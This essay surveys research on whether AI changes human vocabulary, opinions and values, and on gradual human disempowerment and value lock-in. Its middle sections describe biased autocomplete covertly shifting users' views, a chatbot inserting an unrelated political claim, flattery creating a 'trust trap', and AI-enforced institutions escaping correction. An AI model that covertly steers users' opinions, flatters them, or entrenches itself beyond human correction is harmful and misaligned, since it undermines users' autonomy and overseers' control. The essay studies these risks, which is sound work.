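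Other words that the models favored also became more common, and some, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed that way. Of the 36 words that the models favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13. Use of the 36 words typically peaked at about 50% above the expected level. The effect disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in one of 28 earlier months, so a long-running trend can't easily explain it.

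Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose which of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", the chatbot used with each person. Three minutes after the game, with no chatbot present, people described new pictures aloud. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if it had used the alternative. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's word choices, but only over a few minutes. The podcasts suggest that something similar happened across a population over many months.

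A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), had more mixed results. It compared 11 million words of podcast conversation from before 2022 with 11 million from after. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common, but only five of those increases were statistically significant. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be chance. "Realm" and "crucial", which AI also overuses, became significantly rarer. "Align" became more common, but perhaps only because guests on technology podcasts were discussing AI alignment.

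Anderson and colleagues also point out that many of these words were becoming more popular before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT may have amplified a trend that people had started. The synthetic control partly addresses this problem because it accounts for earlier trends. Neither study provides much evidence about the general public, though. Anderson and colleagues expect that an analysis of rural sermons would probably find no change.

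The later decline of "delve" is encouraging because a habit that came from AI went away within about two years. The decline began around the middle of 2024, when people were starting to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was moving to models that used it less. Speakers may have avoided it out of embarrassment, or they may just have come across it less often. People could notice this habit because it was a single odd word, but a slow change in what they expect of a friend would be much harder to notice.

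AI could change people's vocabulary without changing their values. Someone who says "delve" instead of "examine" gives up nothing, and no friend will argue with her about it. But if she came to think that adult children owe their parents less, she would have to act on it, and her parents would probably object. Changes in values are also harder to trace to ChatGPT than the spread of "delve", which was useful to researchers because it was distinctive. Millions of people were already advising others to compromise or see a therapist, as ChatGPT does, so if more people came to believe that advice, ChatGPT would be only one of many possible causes.

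### Opinions that change while people write

Some experiments have measured opinions directly. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who saw favorable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Critical suggestions moved opinion about as far in the other direction.

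The same research group published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing while GPT-3.5 offered phrases in favor of it. On a five-point scale, their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect, so the new information alone can't explain the result.

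The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved toward its position, while those who wrote alone didn't. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

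Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, draws on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions to argue that people who write with AI spend much of their time judging its suggestions, which leaves less for coming up with their own ideas. They still feel in full control because they could always change the text.

The *Science Advances* study measured only short-term effects, but a side experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that some of the influence lasts. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. The participants were chatting rather than writing, so the result may not apply to writing assistants.

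These experiments show that AI can change opinions when someone sets it up to take a side. To trace a change in society to AI, researchers would also have to show that the AI people actually use leans in a particular direction on the subjects they write about, and that its effects outlast those of everything else they read.

AI can also make people's opinions look different when they haven't changed. In the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote its own version of each, based on the person's rating, notes or paragraph. People could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time. Other people, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the AI-assisted ones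 as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The AI-assisted paragraphs also made their writers seem more alike.

AI-written text is a serious problem for anyone who studies values by analyzing posts, reviews or letters to politicians. A country's values could appear to be growing more extreme and more uniform when its people had only started using AI to write. People might then adjust their own views to match what they mistakenly took to be public opinion.

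### How large a survey would have to be

Surveys that ask people to tick a box avoid this distortion, but they need to be very large to detect small changes. Suppose 40% of adults regularly ask AI for advice, and this raises their agreement with a statement by 2 percentage points. If nobody else changes, agreement in the whole population rises by only 0.8 points (0.4 × 2).

A typical pollster might ask 1,500 people before the change and a different 1,500 after it. If opinion is split about evenly, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

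√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

So the usual error is more than twice as large as the effect. The pollster would get a statistically significant result only about 7% of the time, and would get one 5% of the time even if AI had changed nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the number of people in each wave would have to be:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.008² ≈ 61,000

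(The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success.)

Small shifts could add up. If agreement rose by 0.8 points every year, it would be 8 points higher after a decade, and two ordinary polls would almost certainly detect the change. But many other things could also change opinion over a decade, and even a poll of 61,000 people could not show that AI was the cause.

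### Designs that could separate AI from other causes

Companies often launch a product in some countries before others, which gives researchers a natural comparison. In October 2023, the petition website Change.org fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada, eleven weeks before it did so in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions and used a method called difference-in-differences:

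effect of the tool = change in the countries that had it − change in Australia

Anything that affected all four countries equally cancels out. The tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, or roughly half again as long, and made petitions 23% more similar to one another on average. It didn't help petitions attract signatures or comments.

Researchers could use the same method to study values by surveying both groups of countries before and after a launch. But they would need a gap much longer than eleven weeks, and companies have little reason to keep a popular product out of a country for years.

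Bans and outages take AI away from people who already use it. Italy banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023 over data privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored access about four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to compare software developers in Italy with similar developers in France or Portugal. But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that programmers could get around the ban immediately, and that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working. A brief ban is also better suited to studying productivity than values, because losing ChatGPT may slow a programmer's work on the first day, but a change in her views on marriage, for example, is unlikely to reverse that quickly.

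An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning who uses AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, using software that blocked more than thirty popular assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also spent time with more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

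Researchers could easily add questions about values to an experiment like this, but having people give up AI reveals only the effects that depend on continued use. If a woman's views on friendship changed during three years of using ChatGPT, two weeks without it may not change them back, and the results would wrongly suggest that AI had no influence. Volunteers who will give up AI for $40 a week may also be less attached to it than other users.

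Experiments on individuals also miss any effect that passes from users to non-users. Suppose 40% of people use AI, that using it moves their answers by 2 points, and that talking to users moves everyone, including other users, by another point. Users then move by 3 points and non-users by 1. An experiment comparing the two groups would find an effect of 2 points, so a researcher who assumed that non-users hadn't moved would estimate the population's shift at 0.8 points (0.4 × 2). The true shift would be 1.8 points (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1).

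A theory of cultural change would predict that AI's influence spreads from users to the people around them. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a single source that talked to many people changed the word choices even of those who had no direct contact with it. Researchers could measure this spread by randomizing whole schools or towns, so that users and the people around them were in the same group. This would be expensive, and it would work only in places where AI wasn't already common.

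Panels, which survey the same people repeatedly, are more practical. They compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, so chance differences between samples matter less. If people's answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.7, the earlier example would require about 18,000 people instead of 61,000. Panels that began before 2022 are especially valuable, because nobody can go back and ask people what they thought before ChatGPT. But panels don't fully solve the problem that people choose whether to use AI. A divorce, for example, might lead a man to start confiding in a chatbot and to change his views on marriage in the same year.

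The most convincing evidence would be a change that matched the known leanings of one model. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. An episode like this gives researchers one model, one claim and an exact date. If Grok's users came to believe the claim and otherwise similar users of ChatGPT didn't, Grok would be the likely cause. But newspapers covered the story, so many people who had never used Grok also heard the claim.

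Subtler leanings would make better tests. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. Researchers could then predict which opinions would shift among each model's users after an update, and in which direction. Comparing the same users before and after the update would also help with the problem that people may pick a model because they agree with it.

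Comparing the users of different models won't reveal a bias that all the models share, for example about friendship or religion. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and found no case in which two of them significantly distorted writing in opposite directions. A shared bias would probably affect culture the most.

### Proposed indices of human influence

Governments may want a warning before such studies are finished. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much popular content humans create, how common and deep relationships with AI are, and how ideas spread as AI becomes more common. They also suggest testing whether AI can write persuasive prose, affect people emotionally or invent new ideologies, and monitoring how deployed systems influence their users.

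Most of the proposed measures would track how much AI people are exposed to or what AI could do. Only the proposed monitoring comes close to measuring influence, and it would depend on data that AI companies hold. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging whether a social system serves people. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that replaces their influence.

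Sahoo goes further and combines four scores, each between 0 and 1, in a Cultural Human Influence Index:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The weights add up to 1, and citizens' assemblies would set them for each country or region.

| Score | What it measures | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The share of people's attention that goes to work not generated by AI | Ideas that people got from AI and now repeat themselves |
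| Selection | The share of decisions about what audiences see that people meaningfully oversee | Whether their oversight improves anything |
| Participation | Time spent with people, divided by time spent with people and AI | Whether time with AI replaces time with people |
| Diversity | The variety of AI-made culture compared with human-made culture | Which ideas dominate, and whether people are copying AI |

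A podcaster's speech would count as entirely human-produced even if they said "meticulous" because of ChatGPT, although researchers have documented this kind of influence best. The selection score counts oversight as meaningful only if people overrule the AI often enough, so it would credit an editor who overruled a good ranking system at random but not one who correctly agreed with it.

In the earlier example, the widower's participation score fell even though he saw his neighbors as much as ever. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests how to improve the score. Researchers can take AI away from some people at random to find out how much of the time spent with it would otherwise have gone to other people.

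The diversity score is flawed because it can rise when human writing becomes less varied. It divides the Shannon entropy of AI's writing by that of human writing. Shannon entropy measures variety and is highest when every type is equally common. If human writers express four outlooks on life equally often, the entropy of their work is 2 bits. If AI expresses one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, its entropy is about 1.36 bits, and the score is 0.68 (1.36 / 2). The score would be the same whichever outlook AI favored, even a harmful one. If human writers then imitated AI until their work had the same 70–10–10–10 split, the score would rise to 1, the maximum. Sahoo recognizes that the human baseline could shrink in this way and says that the assemblies would then have to reset the minimum score they require.

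Adding the scores together can also hide a decline in one of them. With equal weights, a rise in participation from 0.6 to 0.8 would cancel out a fall in production from 0.9 to 0.7. Sahoo partly deals with this by having regulators step in when any single score falls too far within a year.

None of the four scores measures what people value, so a country could score close to 1 while its values changed for the worse, or close to 0 while its values stayed the same. The index would be more useful as a measure of exposure within a larger study. If values changed most in the places where the scores fell first, and hadn't already been changing faster there, that would be evidence that AI was the cause.

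## Could the change become impossible to reverse?

Tracing a change in values to AI would help people only if they could still do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a gradual loss of human influence could weaken a society's usual ways of correcting its mistakes and might leave humanity unable to recover. But "irreversible" can mean several things, and a remedy for one kind may not work for another.

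Imagine a country where AI systems have decided what schools teach for fifty years. Four things could stop its citizens from taking that decision back:

| Obstacle | How it could arise in the schools | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is able to reverse the change | The AI systems, or the few people who control them, can block any new law | A rival power, or AI's continuing need for human help |
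| Reversal costs too much | Teachers would need years of training, and pupils abroad would get ahead in the meantime | A cheaper substitute, or an agreement between countries to share the cost |
| People no longer want to reverse it | Most adults learned their values from the AI curriculum and approve of it | Contact with people who learned differently, or harm that is hard to explain away |
| People have lost the knowledge they need | Nobody alive has planned a course or written a textbook | Archives, surviving experts or slow relearning |

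A change is irreversible in the strict sense only if nobody is able to reverse it. High costs, contentment and ignorance can also keep people from reversing a change. These obstacles can be temporary, but they might last long enough for someone to make the change permanent.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarizes a 2026 paper in which Sahoo describes how one obstacle can lead to another. People hand work to AI because they are less efficient than it is, their own abilities decline, and eventually they can't resist. If careers last forty years and a profession stops recruiting, about half its members will have retired after twenty years and all of them after forty. Books can preserve much of what they knew, but people can't learn to teach a class of thirty just by reading about it. AI could help people relearn the skill if they trusted it to teach them well.

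### How the economy, the state and culture could weaken one another

People usually expect one part of society to correct another. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence can also spread harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could do something similar, and most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

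The effects could reinforce themselves. Companies would spend profits from AI on lobbying and advertising, which could loosen laws and make the public more favorable to AI. The companies could then replace more workers and make more profit. Sahoo thinks the trouble would start with culture, because people use the values they learn from it to govern both the economy and the state.

Using one system to repair another can also backfire. If AI-made culture began to harm people, a government could decide which kinds to allow. But it would then control much of what citizens read and hear, including about the government itself, so citizens would find it harder to hold the government to account. Giving voters more power wouldn't fully solve this, because AI-made culture might have shaped what they wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares such solutions to a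 shell game, because people keep moving the job of preserving human influence from one system to another.

The same problem arises if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI. Governments now depend on citizens for work and taxes, which gives citizens some leverage. If a government got its revenue by taxing AI companies and paid everyone an income, its citizens would depend on it much more than it depended on them. One of the paper's authors similarly said in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the state would become "more load-bearing". Davidson asked how it could, since property already depends completely on the state. The difference seems to be that governments today also need their citizens.

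Davidson's notes also suggest a partial remedy. The state could use taxes on AI to give everyone an investment fund, and let them spend only the interest. Their income then wouldn't depend on a new political decision each year. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could still repeal the law.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that these links exist, but they don't estimate how strong they are. A simple model shows why the strength matters. Say that AI would directly cost people 10 points of influence in each of the three systems, and that each system passes a fraction k of its total loss on to each of the others. The loss in each system then levels off at:

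10 / (1 − 2k)

If k is 0.1, people lose 12.5 points in each system, only slightly more than if the systems were separate. If k is 0.4, they lose 50 points. At 0.5 or above, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. But the same links would also multiply a recovery. With k at 0.4, reforms that directly restored 2 points in each system would eventually restore 10.

When systems weaken one another, the change becomes harder to reverse because reformers may have to repair several systems at once. This weakening makes reversal impossible only if the links between the systems are strong enough, and nobody has measured how strong they are.

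### Values that AI could preserve for millions of years

A change could also last because somebody wanted it to. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It argues that AGI could perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

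Human institutions change partly because their members die. Monks may keep their founder's rule for 800 years, but each generation reads it a little differently and nobody can ask the founder what it meant. Software doesn't age, and its owners can compare copies to catch errors. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a given digit between checks, the chance that the digit is corrupted in two or more copies is about three in a trillion. An AI system that remembered the founders' intentions could also settle disputes about what they meant.

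Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about technical feasibility, and doesn't show that anyone will set up such an institution. Somebody would need enough power to create it and protect it from rivals. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests they might not need to secure that power for long at first, because a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a government that was certain to stay in office for ten years might use the time to build an AI police force that kept it there for a century.

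In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill also expects the variance in the future's value (roughly, how much better or worse it could still turn out) to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists possible other causes, including institutions enforced by AGI, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings, though he isn't confident that any of these will happen.

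Deliberate preservation is very different from the drift that Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe, but people could lose their influence either way. People in 2400 might still have to live by rules that a committee wrote in 2040 and meant to preserve, whereas under drift, values might change every decade with nobody able to steer them.

Preventing one of these outcomes could make the other more likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson notes that MacAskill wants enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. A body with that much power might also make its own values permanent. Hanson doubts they would last forever, because he expects even a power that dominated Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but that would not help people who lived under it before then.

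People's ability to resist also depends on whether AI still needs them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI systems that share software and hardware. Each family can spend resources on helping people or on copying itself. Families that don't help people make more copies, but a single fault can disable most of a family, and people may choose to restore the systems that helped them. Helping therefore works as insurance, and it can become more common even if no AI system intends to cooperate.

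This protection works only if people know which systems helped them and AI remains bad at restoring itself. In the basic version of the model, once AI can restore itself well enough, selection stops favoring helpful systems even if people judge them perfectly. People can make AI helpful by restricting systems that aren't, but the helpfulness may erode after the restrictions end. However, as long as AI can't restore itself at all, it never drives the human population to zero.

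Lo and Zhao's model is about human survival, and people could survive without having much say over their culture. But the model gives a reason to correct AI systems while they still depend on people, since the same correction might be impossible later.

### Beliefs that people and AI repeat to each other

People might keep the power to reverse a change but see no reason to use it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without anyone lying. In its mathematical model, many people try to estimate an unknown number, and each keeps taking measurements with random errors. An AI system combines their beliefs and tells them the result. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They become more confident, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence.

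The outcome depends on this product:

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth as much. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, trust only needs to be slightly above 0.1 in both directions for this false certainty to develop.

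The group goes wrong because old beliefs gain weight faster than new evidence arrives. With a product of 1.1, an old belief gains 10% in weight each time it goes from the AI to the people and back. After 100 trips, it counts nearly 14,000 times as much as it did at first. People's new measurements are still accurate on average, but they have less and less effect.

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only while trust stays high. If people learned to discount the AI's answers enough to bring the product below 1, the measurements would eventually outweigh the old beliefs. A developer could have the same effect by training the AI to rely less on its users' opinions. They also mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people could counteract lock-in.

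The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with views on four topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for young people. An AI authority summarized the group's views, and the simulated people updated theirs. On all four topics, opinion converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics, so the simulation can't show whether evidence would have changed their minds.

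For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT's models. It covered 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. By their main measure:

- Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.
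- The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model.
- Among the most active 1% of users, new versions were followed by less variety even after the researchers controlled for who the users were, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis of active users with five other measures. All five results were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops happened.

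*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a later study, gives another reason for caution. It followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024. Individual habits barely changed, but changes across the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. Similarly, the variety of messages on a website could fall because different people were posting, without anyone's views changing. The study also compared Copilot with WildChat and found that WildChat contained far too many expert users to represent the public.

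This doesn't refute the Lock-in Hypothesis. Hicke and Tomlinson studied what people used AI for and how they wrote, not what they valued, and Qiu and colleagues' analysis of individual users partly accounts for changes in who the users were. But that analysis covers only very active users of an unusual website. Less varied messages also don't show that people hold false beliefs, since people might be asking about fewer subjects.

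An AI assistant could also hold people back by remembering them too well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper, model people whose assistants learn their values and then pull them back toward what they used to believe. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and so do the values that would suit them best. In the simplest version, a person's values trail behind by a number of time steps equal to:

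(p + u) / (u × w)

Here p is the strength of the assistant's pull, u is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. If w is 0.05, a person the assistant doesn't influence is 20 steps behind. With p and u both at 0.1, the person is 40 steps behind. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

In the model, people judge the assistant by how well it matches their values, so falling behind doesn't make them abandon it. A person and an assistant can agree with each other while both are badly out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and flattery makes it harder to escape.

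Even so, the equations describe a delay rather than a permanent loss. After a single change in circumstances, people would eventually catch up because they keep learning from experience. The model also treats the values that best fit society as the right ones, so an early opponent of footbinding would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be morally necessary.

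### Whether people could respond in time

Davidson thinks the slow pace of gradual disempowerment is a reason to worry about it less. People might notice an AI takeover or a coup too late to stop it. But they could study a gradual loss of influence as it happened, and use powerful AI to help them respond. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone was losing power. He concludes that most work on the problem can wait.

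Footbinding lasted about a thousand years and then ended within a generation, which partly supports his view. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that societies can change radically within years, though they have in mind governments that seize property or revoke rights. But these cases are weak evidence about changes that nobody has the power or knowledge to reverse. Parents didn't have to recover any lost skills to leave their daughters' feet unbound, and nobody stopped them from pledging to do so.

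Davidson observes that culture often changes radically because older people die, and he expects this to stop as lifespans increase. He gives this as a reason to doubt that AI would transform culture as much as his own scenario suggests. But longer lives would also make a harmful change harder to reverse, because the people who had adopted it would still be alive.

Developers can also retrain a model or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this doesn't restore skills that users have lost or remove beliefs they have already passed on to others. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that once a model's preferences have consolidated, retraining it to reverse them will increasingly damage its other abilities. This is only a prediction for now, but researchers could test it by retraining models to reverse a refusal and measuring how much worse they become at other tasks.

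Having time to respond also helps only if people can agree on what to do. Arguing against his own view, Davidson describes a scenario in which hundreds of company owners, executives and officials would have to cooperate. They wouldn't expect to die, so their selfish reasons to act would be weak, and some would refuse any deal with people whose beliefs they despised. Countries might also struggle to verify each other's promises. One country's AI might need to inspect the code and training data of another country's AI to check that it would keep an agreement, and the other country would fear losing them to a rival. Davidson expects fewer people to hold power than in this scenario, which would make agreement easier but also leave everyone else with less say.

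His argument for waiting is most convincing when the obstacle to reversal is cost, because better AI could lower it. AI might also help people recover lost knowledge. Waiting is riskier if people are coming to like the change, since they may not notice what they have lost, or if someone is building an institution that nobody will be able to remove. Some remedies also become impossible after a delay. A government can still pass a tax in 2040, but it can't recover records that everyone has deleted or train apprentices under experts who have died.

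### Keeping a way back

Text that people wrote before chatbots existed is worth saving early because nobody can produce more of it. Developers could use it to train a language model free of AI's influence, and historians could use it to see how values had changed. Reliable records of which newer texts people wrote themselves would add to its value. But a language model trained only on old writing would reproduce old prejudices and might hold its users back, as the slow assistants do in Tomašev and colleagues' model. The archive would therefore be more useful for comparison and repair than for everyday advice.

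People could also avoid depending on a few similar AI systems. Sahoo proposes minimum levels of diversity in AI-made culture and independent audits of the cultures represented in training data. He compares cultural diversity to biodiversity, which makes an ecosystem less likely to collapse all at once.

In the model by Qiu and colleagues, diversity could help in another way. If 100 people and one AI system trust each other at a level of 0.15, the product of the group size and the two trust levels is 2.25, and the group settles on a false belief. If the same people are divided equally among four separate systems, the product for each group is about 0.56, and every group approaches the truth. This works only if the systems don't learn from one another and trust stays the same. If the AIs gave each user more weight because they had fewer users, the result could be four echo chambers instead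 of one.

Preserving skills is harder, because people have to keep using them. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on depending on AI for thinking, asks which abilities people need to preserve and which they can safely hand over. Nobody has a complete answer, but a sensible start would be the ability to check AI systems and run essential services without them. Schools and hospitals could hold regular exercises without AI, as ships' crews practice for emergencies. Sahoo would also require AI companies to share licensing revenue with human artists and writers, so people could still make a living from creative work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their output to be easy to understand, so people could still navigate law and science on their own.

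Competition could undermine limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them. Countries face the same pressure. If one country's economy grows by 3% a year because it restricts AI, while an otherwise identical country's grows by 4%, the first economy will be about a fifth smaller than the second after 25 years. The most powerful countries might then be those whose citizens had given up the most influence.

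Individuals may also leave the work to others. In Lo and Zhao's model, everyone can benefit when some people identify and reward helpful AI, so each person is tempted to avoid the effort. Similarly, few people may want to spend their evenings practicing a skill that society might need in thirty years.

Sahoo proposes an international body that would let AI systems approved in one member country operate in the others, so companies would gain customers by following the rules. It could also recommend suspending risky products. With this body in place, each country would lose less by acting, but large countries would still have to join.

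The cheapest measures are the most likely to survive competition. A few libraries could keep an archive of human writing for everyone, even if most governments took no interest. But keeping thousands of people in practice at work that AI does better would cost money every year, and a country that did it alone would have to cover the full cost.
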